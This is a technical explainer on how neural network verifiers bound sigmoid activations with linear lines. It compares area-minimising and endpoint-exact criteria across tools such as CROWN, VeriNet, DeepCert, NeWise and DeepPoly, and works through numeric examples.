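# What makes a linear bound on a sigmoid tightest: single-neuron criteria and the certified bound of the whole network

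## How a verifier uses straight lines in place of a sigmoid

Neural network verification uses computation to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A common requirement is robustness. A classifier scores each possible class and returns the one with the highest score. It is robust at an input x₀, for a radius ε, if it returns the same class for every input within distance ε of x₀. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), so for an image, no pixel value may change by more than ε. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a failure, in which a photograph of a dog is altered within a radius of 0.05. A network labels the altered photograph "automobile" with probability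 62% and "dog" with probability 16%, although a person still sees a dog.

Testing can find such a picture, but it cannot show that none exists. Exact verifiers can prove this, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that they run in exponential time. One of them, Reluplex, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. That network used the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which has two straight pieces. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has none. Like tanh and arctan, it is S-shaped: it increases everywhere, curves upward (is convex) to the left of an inflection point and curves downward (is concave) to the right of it. For all three functions, the inflection point is at 0.

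Most practical verifiers give up exactness and enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. They then use these lines to bound the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The network is robust if every margin stays positive over all allowed inputs. The certified bound is a number that the margin provably never falls below, so a positive certified bound for every rival class proves robustness. A bound of zero or less is inconclusive, because the network may fail on some allowed input or the lines may be too loose.

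The certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. Tools usually find it by binary search, raising the radius when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails. Many papers call this radius the "certified lower bound" because it is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. The certified bound on a margin is a different quantity.

### From the output back to the input

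A neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs σ(z). The verifier first computes the neuron's input interval [l, u], which provably contains every value z can take over the allowed network inputs. It then chooses a lower line h_L and an upper line h_U such that h_L(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ h_U(z) for every z in [l, u]. The lines may cross the curve outside this interval, because z never takes those values. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended this scheme to sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks with a method named CROWN.

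Suppose an output is y = cσ(z), where z lies in [−2, 2], and the verifier needs a lower bound on y. Two valid lines, rounded to three decimals, are 0.105z + 0.329 below the sigmoid and 0.105z + 0.671 above it. The sign of c determines which line the verifier uses.

With c = 3, multiplying σ(z) ≥ h_L(z) by 3 keeps the direction of the inequality, so y ≥ 0.315z + 0.988. The right-hand side is smallest at z = −2, where it equals 0.358. With c = −3, multiplication reverses the inequality, so the upper line gives the lower bound y ≥ −0.315z − 2.012, which is smallest at z = 2, where it equals −2.642. Using the lower line here would give −1.618, which is not a valid lower bound because y = −2.642 at z = 2. To bound the output from below, the verifier therefore uses the lower line when the coefficient is positive and the upper line when it is negative. To bound the output from above, it swaps the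 two lines.

A network's output is a sum of many such terms, and backsubstitution applies the sign rule to them one layer at a time. The verifier starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each neuron by the line that the sign rule gives for its coefficient, which leaves a linear expression in that layer's sums z. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes the weights, collects the new coefficients and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. Over the box of inputs within ε of the centre x₀ in each coordinate, the smallest value of this linear expression is its value at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

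A network with two neurons is enough to show the gain. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], let the neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the margin be 0.5 + 2σ(z₁) − σ(z₂). Both input intervals are [−2, 2]. This time take the steeper lines 0.2041z + 0.4727 below and 0.2041z + 0.5273 above, which are also valid. The first neuron has a positive coefficient and gets the lower line, the second has a negative one and gets the upper line. After substitution,

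margin ≥ 0.9181 + 0.2041x₁ + 0.6123x₂,

and the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it is 0.102. The margin is positive on the whole box, and the proof is complete. The true minimum of the margin is about 0.234, so the lines have cost more than half of it.

If the verifier used only the constant bounds σ(z₁) ≥ 0.119 and σ(z₂) ≤ 0.881, it would get 0.5 + 0.238 − 0.881 = −0.142 and prove nothing. These two extremes cannot occur together, because the first requires x₁ = −1 and the second requires x₁ = 1. Unlike constants, lines keep the dependence on x₁ in the calculation.

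The same reasoning favours bounding the margin, the correct class's score minus the rival's, as a single expression. If a verifier instead bounds the correct class from below and the rival from above separately, terms the scores share no longer cancel. In a small example, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add an extra output neuron that computes the difference.

The input intervals come from the same procedure. For the first hidden layer, they follow directly from the box of inputs. For each neuron in a deeper layer, the verifier runs backsubstitution twice, once to bound z from below and once from above, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) describes. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. More importantly for the choice of lines, a loose line in an early layer widens the input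 intervals of later layers, which forces looser lines there.

A verifier could fit the curve more closely with several lines on each side. The 2022 paper gives the usual reason for using only one, which is that the number of constraints would otherwise grow exponentially from layer to layer. With one line on each side, backsubstitution also gives a bound as tight as a general solver's. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proves that this bound is the exact optimum of the corresponding linear program, provided that both methods use the same lines and use them consistently for every neuron they bound. Under those conditions, only better lines can improve the certified bound.

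### Three shapes of interval

The freedom in choosing a line depends on where the input interval [l, u] lies relative to the sigmoid's inflection point. The line can be a chord, which joins the points on the curve at l and u, or a tangent, which matches the curve's value and slope at one point.

If the interval [l, u] lies in the convex part of the sigmoid (u ≤ 0), the curve lies on or below its chord. The chord is the tightest upper line, because every upper line must be at least as high as the curve at both ends, where the chord meets the curve. A convex curve also lies on or above each of its tangents, so the verifier may use the tangent at any point of [l, u] as the lower line.

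Where the sigmoid is concave (l ≥ 0), the chord instead lies below the curve and is the tightest lower line. The tangent at any point of the interval is a valid upper line.

When an interval crosses the inflection point (l < 0 < u), the upper and lower lines need separate tests. For the upper line, the verifier extends the tangent at u back to l. If the tangent is on or above the curve at l, it is valid, and the verifier can choose a tangent at any point between u and the point where a line from the left end of the curve just touches the curve further right. If the tangent is below the curve at l, so is every other tangent in the concave part, and only the chord remains. Lyu and colleagues state the condition in this form. Equivalently, there is a choice of upper line when the curve at u is less steep than the chord. The test for the lower line is the mirror image, with the tangent at l extended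 forward to u.

An interval can therefore cross the inflection point and still allow only one choice for the upper or lower line. On [−3, 0.5] the chord has slope 0.164, while the sigmoid has slope 0.235 at 0.5. A line through the curve's left endpoint would be tangent to the curve only near 1.26, beyond the end of the interval, so the upper line must be the chord, just as if the whole interval lay in the convex part. The curve's slope at −3 is only 0.045, so the lower line can be any of a range of tangents. On [−2, 2] the chord has slope 0.190 and the curve has slope 0.105 at both ends, so both the upper and lower lines can be chosen from a range of tangents.

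### The envelope and its supporting lines

One construction, a pair of envelopes, covers all of these cases. The upper envelope of a function on an interval [l, u] is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the function, like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. The lower envelope is the highest convex curve that is nowhere above the function. Salman and colleagues show that for tanh the two envelopes together consist of two straight segments and parts of the curve itself, and the same is true of the sigmoid. On [−2, 2], the sigmoid's upper envelope is a straight segment from the left end to the point near 0.92 where the segment is tangent to the curve, and the sigmoid itself from there on.

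A straight line lies above the function exactly when it lies above the upper envelope. For a given slope m, the lowest valid line has an intercept equal to the largest value of σ(x) − mx on the interval. For the sigmoid, finding this value takes at most four evaluations, since the maximum must be at an end of the interval or at one of the two points where the curve has slope m. With m = 0.15 on [−2, 2], those points are −1.49 and 1.49. The values of σ(x) − 0.15x are 0.419 at −2, 0.407 at −1.49, 0.593 at 1.49 and 0.581 at 2, so the lowest valid line is 0.15x + 0.593, which touches the curve at 1.49.

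Every slope gives a valid line in this way, but many of these lines are useless. Let a_max be the steepest slope of the upper envelope. Kern and colleagues prove that for any valid upper line steeper than a_max, another valid line with slope a_max is strictly lower everywhere on the interval except perhaps at l. A matching lemma covers lines flatter than the envelope's smallest slope, where the possible exception is u. They use these results to restrict the slopes over which their tool searches.

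To prove the first lemma, we start with a line above the envelope that is steeper than a_max. It can touch the envelope only at the left end, l, and if it doesn't touch, we can lower it until it does. We then rotate it about that point until its slope is a_max. The envelope's slope never exceeds a_max, so the rotated line is still above the envelope, and to the right of l it is lower than the original line.

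On [−2, 2], the slopes of the sigmoid's upper envelope run from 0.105 to 0.204. The lowest valid upper line of slope 0.25 is 0.25x + 0.619. It meets the curve at −2 and reaches 1.119 at 2, whereas the line of slope 0.204 through the same point at −2 reaches only 0.935. The simplest upper bound is the constant 0.881, the sigmoid's largest value on the interval. The tangent at 2 equals this constant at 2 and is lower everywhere else, down to 0.461 at −2.

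Removing every valid line that another valid line improves on everywhere leaves the supporting lines, which touch the envelope. The table gives four of the upper supporting lines on [−2, 2], with the sigmoid's values for comparison.

| Upper line touches the sigmoid at | Slope | Height at −2 | Height at 0 | Height at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and about 0.92 | 0.204 | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.935 |
| 1.2 | 0.178 | 0.199 | 0.555 | 0.911 |
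| 1.49 | 0.150 | 0.293 | 0.593 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.461 | 0.671 | 0.881 |
| (the sigmoid itself) | | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |

Between the first and last rows, there is a supporting line for every touching point from 0.92 to 2. A touching point further left does not work. The tangent at 0.5, for instance, is 0.035 at −2, well below the curve. The lower supporting lines are the upper ones rotated 180 degrees about (0, 0.5). They range from the tangent at −2, with slope 0.105 and height 0.329 at zero, to the line through the right end that touches the curve near −0.92, with slope 0.204 and height 0.473 at zero.

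No line in this family is better than another over the whole interval. The steepest and flattest upper lines cross near 1.45. The steep line is closer to the sigmoid to the left of that point and is exact at −2, where the flat line is 0.342 too high. The flat line is closer to the right of it and is exact at 2, where the steep line is 0.055 too high. Lyu and colleagues call a line tighter than another only if it is closer to the function throughout the interior of the interval, so the tightest line need not be unique. They also prove that replacing lines with tighter ones never worsens the certified bound when the verifier uses one consistent set of lines, and they have seen tighter lines worsen the bound without that condition. Neither result ranks one supporting line above another, because none is closer to the sigmoid throughout the interval.

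The choice of lines still affects the certified margin. In the two-neuron network above, the steepest lines certified a margin of 0.102, while the flattest ones, the tangents at −2 and 2, certify only 0.068 for the same inputs. For an interval like [−2, 2], CROWN's rule takes the steepest upper line, which passes through the left end. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, argue that fixed lines on S-shaped functions can be far too loose, and instead let the lines rotate around the sigmoid. Both approaches need a criterion for ranking supporting lines, and the geometry of a single curve does not supply one.

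## The first view: the tightest line encloses the least area

A supporting line that lies close to the sigmoid at one end of the interval is loose at the other end. The area rule selects the line with the smallest total gap from the curve over the whole interval. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) defines the optimal line for S-shaped functions this way, and the rule is built into VeriNet, a verifier from Imperial College London. Among valid lines, the optimal upper line minimises the integral of h_U(z) − σ(z) from l to u, and the optimal lower line minimises the integral of σ(z) − h_L(z) over the same interval.

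### Only the height at the midpoint matters

Henriksen and Lomuscio call this minimisation difficult, because it contains a non-linear integral and the line must stay above the curve at every point of the interval. A simple property of straight lines removes most of the difficulty. Let m = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint of the interval. Whatever height a straight line gains on one side of m, it loses on the other, so its average height over the interval is h_U(m). Hence

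area between line and curve = (u − l) · h_U(m) − area under the curve.

Because the width u − l and the area under the curve are the same for every line, the least-area line is the valid line that is lowest at the midpoint.

No valid upper line can pass below the upper envelope. The envelope is concave, so it has a supporting line at the midpoint m, which touches it there and stays on or above it everywhere else. The least-area line is always such a line, and for the sigmoid it is unique because the envelope has no corners inside the interval.

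If the envelope is the chord, the least-area line is also the chord. Otherwise the envelope follows the curve from some touching point d up to u, and if l < 0 it may begin with a straight segment from the left end of the curve to d. When the midpoint m is at or beyond d, the least-area line is the tangent at m. When m is short of d, the tangent at m is not a valid bound, and the least-area line runs along the straight segment, passing through the left end of the curve and touching the curve at d.

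On [1, 3], where the sigmoid is concave, the tangent at 2 encloses an area of 0.026 with the curve. The tangents at 1 and 3 enclose 0.120 and 0.079. For a short interval of width w on one side of the inflection point, the tangent at the midpoint m encloses about |σ″(m)|w³/24, and a tangent at either end encloses about four times as much.

The tangent to the sigmoid at 0, the midpoint of [−2, 2], is 0.25z + 0.5. It equals 0 at z = −2, where the sigmoid is 0.119, so it is not a valid upper line. The straight segment of the envelope ends well to the right of the midpoint, so the least-area lines are the steepest supporting lines, 0.2041z + 0.5273 above and 0.2041z + 0.4727 below. These are parallel and 0.0546 apart, so they enclose an area of 0.0546 × 4, or about 0.22. The tangents at −2 and 2 are 0.342 apart and enclose 1.37, more than six times as much. The constants 0.119 and 0.881 enclose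 3.05.

### How VeriNet computes the line

Henriksen and Lomuscio reach the same three cases without the envelope. They write the area as a function A(t) of the point t at which a tangent touches the curve, and differentiate it. After simplification their derivative is

A′(t) = σ″(t) · (u − l) · (m − t).

In the concave part, σ″ is negative, so the area shrinks as t moves towards m and grows again beyond it. If the tangent at m is valid, it is best. Otherwise, the best is the valid tangent that touches closest to m, and this tangent passes through the left end of the curve.

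VeriNet tests the cases in that order. It uses the chord if the chord is no steeper than the curve at u. Otherwise, it uses the midpoint tangent if the tangent's height at l is at least σ(l). Checking only l is enough because the curve is convex to the left of the inflection point, so a tangent that cuts the curve there must also be below it at l.

Only the third case has no closed formula, and VeriNet solves it by iteration. It starts at t₀ = u, computes the slope of the line from the left end of the curve to the curve at t₀, and takes as t₁ the point in the concave part where the sigmoid has that slope. It then repeats the step from t₁. On [−2, 2] the sequence is 2, 1.068, 0.920, 0.917, so three steps are enough for most purposes. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that the points decrease and never pass the exact answer, so every tangent along the way is valid and the program can stop after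 a fixed number of steps without losing soundness. They state that VeriNet does not guard against floating-point errors.

### Why area is a reasonable thing to minimise

In a network with one hidden layer, backsubstitution gives a linear expression that is smallest at some allowed input x*. The certified bound equals the true margin at x* minus a loss for each neuron. Each loss is the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient times the gap between the sigmoid and its linear bound at z, the neuron's input at x*.

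In the two-neuron network of the previous section, x* is the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the margin is 0.238. The first neuron receives −2 and the second receives 0. With the least-area lines, the losses at the two neurons are 0.109 and 0.027, which leaves a certified bound of 0.102. With the tangents at −2 and 2, the losses are 0 and 0.171, which leaves a bound of 0.068.

When the verifier draws the lines, x* is still unknown. If the loss is equally likely to occur at every z in [l, u], the expected gap is the average gap, which is the area divided by the width. The area rule is the right choice under exactly that assumption. It gives equal weight to all values in the interval, including values near the ends that the neuron may rarely receive.

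The rule also needs only a constant amount of computation per neuron, because each line depends only on l and u. The verifier can therefore use the same lines for every rival class, which meets the consistency condition under which Lyu and colleagues proved that tighter lines never worsen the bound. Searching for better lines can take much longer. In *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*, Wu and Zhang report that the search-based tool from Lyu and colleagues took between 19 and 92 minutes per image on average, depending on the network and the distance measure, whereas a verifier with fixed rules took at most 17 seconds.

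The earliest evidence for the rule comes from ReLU networks. When the input interval of a ReLU contains 0, every line az with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. Its height at the midpoint m is am, so the area rule sets a = 1 if m is positive and a = 0 if m is negative. Zhang and colleagues (2018) use this choice in CROWN and justify it by the area. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN, so the comparison isolates the effect of the lower lines. The area rule gave average certified radii 19% to 26% larger on two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. This is good evidence for the ReLU, whose lower lines all pass through its corner at 0. A sigmoid has no such corner, so the gain may be a different size.

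Other tools adopted the criterion because it suits automatic construction. The area is a linear function of a line's slope and intercept. If a tool requires the line to be above the curve only at sample points, rather than everywhere, finding the least-area line becomes a linear program with two unknowns, whatever the activation function. The line may dip below the curve between samples, in which case the tool must repair it. Kern and colleagues list several synthesis methods among those that minimise area. LinSyn, by Paulsen and colleagues, samples the function and then checks the line with a solver for arithmetic formulas. SOL, by Biktairov and colleagues, uses a known limit on how steeply the function can change. Both compute one line per neuron, and repeating the check for each new candidate line would take a lot of computation.

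Kern and colleagues object that such lines are optimal only locally and may not give the best bound at the output. Their search over slopes still needs a starting line, and the least-area line is convenient because its slope always lies in the range they allow.

### CROWN, CNN-Cert, DeepCert and Taylor expansions

Several verifiers use fixed rules that resemble the area rule, but without a stated criterion for S-shaped functions. These rules agree with the area rule on some intervals and differ widely from it on others.

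When the interval lies on one side of the inflection point, one of CROWN's two bounds is the chord and the other can be any tangent. According to Wu and Zhang, CROWN's code uses the tangent at the midpoint, which is the least-area line. When the interval crosses the inflection point, CROWN always draws the upper line through the left end of the curve and the lower line through the right end, each tangent to the curve at a point found by binary search. If that point falls outside the interval, Zhang and colleagues (2018) permit the chord, whereas Wu and Zhang describe CROWN as keeping the tangent line, which is valid but looser.

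According to Wu and Zhang, CNN-Cert, a verifier for convolutional networks, follows the same pattern on crossing intervals, except that it uses the chord wherever the chord is valid.

Wu and Zhang's tool, DeepCert, finds its bounding lines in constant time by comparing the slope of the chord with the slope of the curve at both ends. If the curve is steeper than the chord at l and flatter at u, the lower line is the chord and the upper line is the tangent parallel to it. If the curve is flatter at l and steeper at u, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the parallel tangent. If the curve is flatter at both ends, DeepCert uses the same two lines as CROWN. An S-shaped curve cannot be steeper than the chord at both ends.

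The table gives the area between the sigmoid and the upper line that each rule selects.

| Input interval | Area rule (VeriNet) | DeepCert | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| [−1, 4] | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.586 |
| [−2, 6] | 1.17 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| [−1, 8] | 1.05 | 1.37 | 4.28 |

On a short interval, the parallel tangent touches the sigmoid near the midpoint, so DeepCert and VeriNet often draw almost the same line. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues (2022), who found that neither tool was consistently ahead on trained networks. The rules differ more on wide, lopsided intervals. On [−1, 8], CROWN's upper line reaches 2.39 at the right end, although the sigmoid never exceeds 1. A horizontal line at the sigmoid's largest value on the interval would enclose an area of only 1.31, less than DeepCert's line and less than a third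 of CROWN's.

Parallel lines still have an advantage that area does not measure, and it matters for VeriNet. VeriNet carries one linear expression through the network, built from the lower lines, instead of separate upper and lower expressions. For each neuron, it adds an error value equal to the largest gap between that neuron's two lines.

On [−1, 8], both rules use the chord as the lower line. VeriNet's upper line is 0.336 above the chord on average but 0.574 above it at the left end, so its error value is 0.574. DeepCert's upper line is 0.372 above the chord throughout. No valid upper line can have a smaller error, because the sigmoid itself rises 0.372 above the chord at one point. DeepCert's line would therefore give VeriNet a smaller error than the line that Henriksen and Lomuscio call optimal. For ReLU neurons, they use two parallel lines instead of the lines of least area.

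Lines can also come from a Taylor expansion, an approach associated with the verifier RobustVerifier. A first-order expansion approximates the function by its tangent at a chosen point, and bounds on the error turn that tangent into parallel upper and lower lines. Expanding the sigmoid at 0 on [−2, 2] gives 0.25z + 0.5, with an error between −0.119 and 0.119. The lines, 0.25z + 0.619 and 0.25z + 0.381, enclose an area of 0.95, more than four times the least possible. Their slope is steeper than any slope of the envelopes, so neither is a supporting line. On a one-sided interval, expanding at the midpoint does better, because the tangent there is the least-area line on one side of the curve.

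### A recent use in control

Fixed rules remain in use where a verifier must bound a network many times. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) study control barrier functions, which certify the safety of a controlled system such as a vehicle or a robot arm. Such a function assigns a number to every state of the system. It must be negative in all unsafe states, and its rate of change must satisfy a condition that lets the controller keep the system in states where the function is not negative. When a neural network represents this function, the verifier needs linear bounds on the network and its gradient.

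Vertovec and colleagues compute these bounds on small regions of the state space and split a region whenever the result is inconclusive. One of their benchmarks needed more than three million regions, so a formula that gives each line directly is useful. Splitting also makes a poor line less loose. By the cubic formula above, halving a short one-sided interval cuts the area between the sigmoid and its midpoint tangent to about an eighth.

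They ran all their experiments with tanh. On one-sided intervals their tanh lines are the chord and the midpoint tangent, as the area rule requires. Their sigmoid formulas instead use the tangent at the end nearer to the inflection point. On [1, 3] the area between this tangent and the curve is 0.120, compared with 0.026 for the midpoint tangent. On a crossing interval the sigmoid formulas use two lines parallel to the chord. On [−2, 2] these enclose an area of 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the lines the area rule gives.

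For tanh on crossing intervals, Vertovec and colleagues use the tangent at l as the lower line and the tangent at u as the upper line. Both are valid on a balanced interval such as [−2, 2], but the formulas in their appendix don't check for lopsided ones. On [−0.1, 5], the tangent at −0.1 reaches about 4.95 at 5, where tanh is just below 1, so it is not a lower bound.

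## The second view: the tightest line is exact at the ends of the interval

The area rule weights every value in the input interval equally, but backsubstitution uses the worst case, which for a single neuron is always at one end of the interval. Under the sign rule, a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its upper line. That line rises from left to right, so the neuron's term is smallest at u. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets its lower line, and its term is smallest at l. Other neurons may move the worst-case input away from these ends, but the single-neuron case is still a good reason to make the upper line exact at u and the lower line exact at l.

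In the earlier example y = 3σ(z), with z in [−2, 2], the lower line that is exact at −2 gave the true minimum, 0.358. The least-area line equals only 0.065 at −2, so it gives y ≥ 0.194.

Zhang and colleagues built the tool NeWise on a rule of this kind. They base their argument for the rule on the range of values each neuron can output.

### The rule and its three cases

Under this definition, an upper line is the tightest for a neuron if it meets the curve at the upper end of the interval, so that h_U(u) = σ(u), and encloses the least area with the curve among the valid lines that do so. A lower line is the tightest if it meets the curve at the lower end, so that h_L(l) = σ(l), and encloses the least area among the valid lines that meet that condition.

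If the upper line must pass through the curve's right endpoint, only its slope is free. A steeper line through that point is lower everywhere to the left of it, so the steepest valid line is the tightest at every point of the interval and in total area. The line cannot be steeper than the curve at u, or it would fall below the curve just left of u, and it cannot be steeper than the chord, or it would be below the curve at l. For an S-shaped function, a line that meets both conditions is valid on the whole interval. The upper line therefore has slope min(k, σ′(u)), where k = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l) is the slope of the chord, and by symmetry the lower line has slope min(k, σ′(l)).

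Zhang and colleagues write the same result as three cases.

| Slopes | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| σ′(l) < k < σ′(u) | chord: σ(l) + k(z − l) | tangent at l: σ(l) + σ′(l)(z − l) |
| σ′(u) < k < σ′(l) | tangent at u: σ(u) + σ′(u)(z − u) | chord: σ(u) + k(z − u) |
| σ′(l) < k and σ′(u) < k | tangent at u: σ(u) + σ′(u)(z − u) | tangent at l: σ(l) + σ′(l)(z − l) |

NeWise, VeriNet and DeepCert all use the chord wherever it is valid, but they choose the other lines differently. For those, NeWise always takes the flattest supporting line, whereas VeriNet takes the one that is lowest at the midpoint.

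On [−2, 2] the third case applies, so the lines are the tangents at −2 and 2. Over the interval, the lower line has a minimum of 0.119 and the upper line a maximum of 0.881, the same as the sigmoid's own minimum and maximum. The least-area lines of Henriksen and Lomuscio allow outputs from 0.065 to 0.935, a range 14% wider, but the endpoint lines enclose about six times the area (1.37 against 0.22).

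The comparison changes with the interval. The table gives the height of the least-area upper line at the right end, where the endpoint line always equals the sigmoid. It also gives the area between each upper line and the curve.

| Input interval | Sigmoid at u | Least-area line at u | Area, least-area line | Area, endpoint line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.881 | 0.935 | 0.109 | 0.683 |
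| [−1, 4] | 0.982 | 1.190 | 0.383 | 0.984 |
| [−2, 6] | 0.998 | 1.301 | 1.17 | 2.03 |
| [−1, 8] | 1.000 | 1.099 | 1.05 | 1.30 |

In the last three rows, the least-area line allows outputs above 1, which no sigmoid can produce. On [−1, 8], the endpoint line encloses only about a quarter more area than the least possible. It also encloses less area than DeepCert's line, which reaches a height of 1.37 at the right end.

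### Overestimated ranges widen later intervals

Loose lines in one layer widen the input intervals of the next, and Zhang and colleagues designed their endpoint rule to limit this. They judge a line by how much it overestimates the neuron's output range, and their rule reduces that overestimate to zero.

The effect builds up along a chain of single neurons. Suppose the first neuron receives values in [−2, 2] and every later neuron receives 5σ(z) − 2.5, where z is the previous neuron's input. Each input interval is symmetric about 0, so one number describes it.

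| Input interval of | Endpoint lines (exact) | Least-area lines |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron | ±2.00 | ±2.00 |
| second neuron | ±1.90 | ±2.18 |
| third neuron | ±1.85 | ±2.32 |
| fourth neuron | ±1.82 | ±2.43 |

The true intervals shrink along the chain, but the intervals from the least-area lines grow. By the fourth neuron, the least-area intervals are a third wider than the true ones, although the least-area lines are much closer to the curve on average.

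This example suits the endpoint rule because every neuron in the chain reaches the top of its interval at the same network input, so only exactness at the ends matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule is the best possible for networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, which behave the same way. In most networks, two neurons of one layer reach their upper ends at different inputs. The verifier may then compute the exact range of each neuron and still overestimate the range of their sum. This happens in the two-neuron network of the earlier sections, where the least-area lines certified the larger margin. Zhang and colleagues describe their definition as a heuristic.

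### The evidence from VeriNet and DeepCert

The heuristic is based on an observation about two other tools, VeriNet and DeepCert. Zhang and colleagues chose two sigmoid networks with five hidden layers each, one on which VeriNet certified the larger radius and one on which DeepCert did. They ran both tools on each network and recorded the input interval that each tool computed for every neuron.

For each neuron, let [l, u] be VeriNet's interval and [l′, u′] DeepCert's. They plotted three relative differences, layer by layer:

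- the difference in width, ((u − l) − (u′ − l′))/(u′ − l′)
- the difference at the lower end, (l − l′)/l′
- the difference at the upper end, (u − u′)/u′

On the network that favoured VeriNet, its intervals were mostly narrower than DeepCert's in every layer but one from the second to the output. From layer to layer, VeriNet's lower bounds drifted above DeepCert's and its upper bounds drifted below them. On the network that favoured DeepCert, all three trends were reversed. They conclude that the tool with the larger certified radius also tends to have narrower intervals in the intermediate layers.

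The width is the most reliable of the three measures. They took a positive difference at the lower end to mean that VeriNet's lower end was higher, and therefore better, but this is true only when l′ is positive. If DeepCert's lower end is −2 and VeriNet's is −1.9, VeriNet's is better, but the formula gives −0.05. Many intervals in a sigmoid network include 0 and so have a negative lower end.

The correlation between interval widths and radii doesn't prove that narrower intervals cause larger radii. A tool's lines determine both its intermediate intervals and its final bound on the margin, so the two would tend to tighten together even if the intermediate intervals had little influence on the final bound. The last layer in the plots is the output layer, whose intervals are almost the certified result. A stricter test would give both tools the same intermediate intervals and check whether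 the difference in radius disappeared. Two networks are also a small sample, especially since each was picked for its outcome.

There is also little difference to explain, since the average radii of VeriNet and DeepCert differed by at most about 3% on each of the 20 networks used to compare the tools.

Narrowing an interval can never force a verifier to use a worse line, because any line that is valid on a wide interval is also valid on a narrower interval inside it. The plots don't show whether exact output ranges are the best way to get narrow intervals. Neither VeriNet nor DeepCert uses the endpoint rule, and both overestimate a neuron's output range on [−2, 2] by the same amount because they draw the same lines there.

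### The same idea in DeepZ and DeepPoly

Lines that keep the exact output range are older than NeWise. A group at ETH Zurich used them in two earlier verifiers. The first was DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented in 2018. DeepZ encloses the values of each layer in a zonotope, a shape that restricts every neuron to a pair of parallel lines. For the sigmoid, they first require the lower line to pass through the curve at l and the upper line to pass through it at u. If the common slope is λ, the area between the lines is

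(σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l)) · (u − l),

which shrinks as λ grows. Both lines are valid as long as λ is at most min(σ′(l), σ′(u)), so DeepZ uses that value. This is the endpoint rule with the added condition that the two lines are parallel.

The second verifier was DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. DeepPoly gives each neuron an upper and a lower line that need not be parallel. Its lines for the sigmoid and tanh pass through the same two points as NeWise's, and only the slopes can differ:

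- The lower line has the slope k of the chord if l > 0, and min(σ′(l), σ′(u)) otherwise.
- The upper line has slope k if u ≤ 0, and min(σ′(l), σ′(u)) otherwise.

DeepPoly and NeWise use the same lines on an interval to one side of the inflection point, and on a crossing interval that is symmetric about 0, where the curve is equally steep at both ends. They differ on lopsided crossing intervals. On [−1, 4], the curve has slope 0.197 at the left end and 0.018 at the right end, and the chord has slope 0.143. NeWise uses the chord as the lower line. DeepPoly uses a line of slope 0.018, which reaches only 0.357 at z = 4, where the sigmoid is 0.982.

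The table gives the area between the sigmoid and the lower line. All three tools draw the same upper line on these intervals.

| Input interval | DeepZ | DeepPoly | NeWise |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| [−1, 4] | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.58 |

Lines that are exact at the ends of the interval suit DeepPoly because it stores a numerical output range for each neuron alongside the two lines, and this range must contain every value the lines allow. With such lines, DeepPoly can store [σ(l), σ(u)]. For the ReLU, it chooses the lower line by area, as CROWN does. On [−1, 3] the area rule selects the line z, so DeepPoly must store −1 as the neuron's lowest output, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh and colleagues thus prioritize a small area for the ReLU and a tight output range for the sigmoid.

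Rounding errors can make a line that should touch the curve exactly at the ends cross it instead. Singh and colleagues note that a computed chord often cuts the curve slightly before u when the perturbation is small. When DeepPoly detects this, it uses two constants instead, σ(l) rounded down and σ(u) rounded up, which keep the range almost exact but do not depend on z.

NeWise's lines are at least as close to the sigmoid as DeepPoly's everywhere on the interval. Both rules draw a line through the same point, and DeepPoly's slope is never steeper than NeWise's, because the average slope of an S-shaped curve over an interval is at least the smaller of its slopes at the two ends. By the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, replacing DeepPoly's lines with NeWise's therefore cannot weaken the certified bound of a verifier that uses one consistent set of lines.

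## The third view: tightness must be judged on the inputs the neuron really receives

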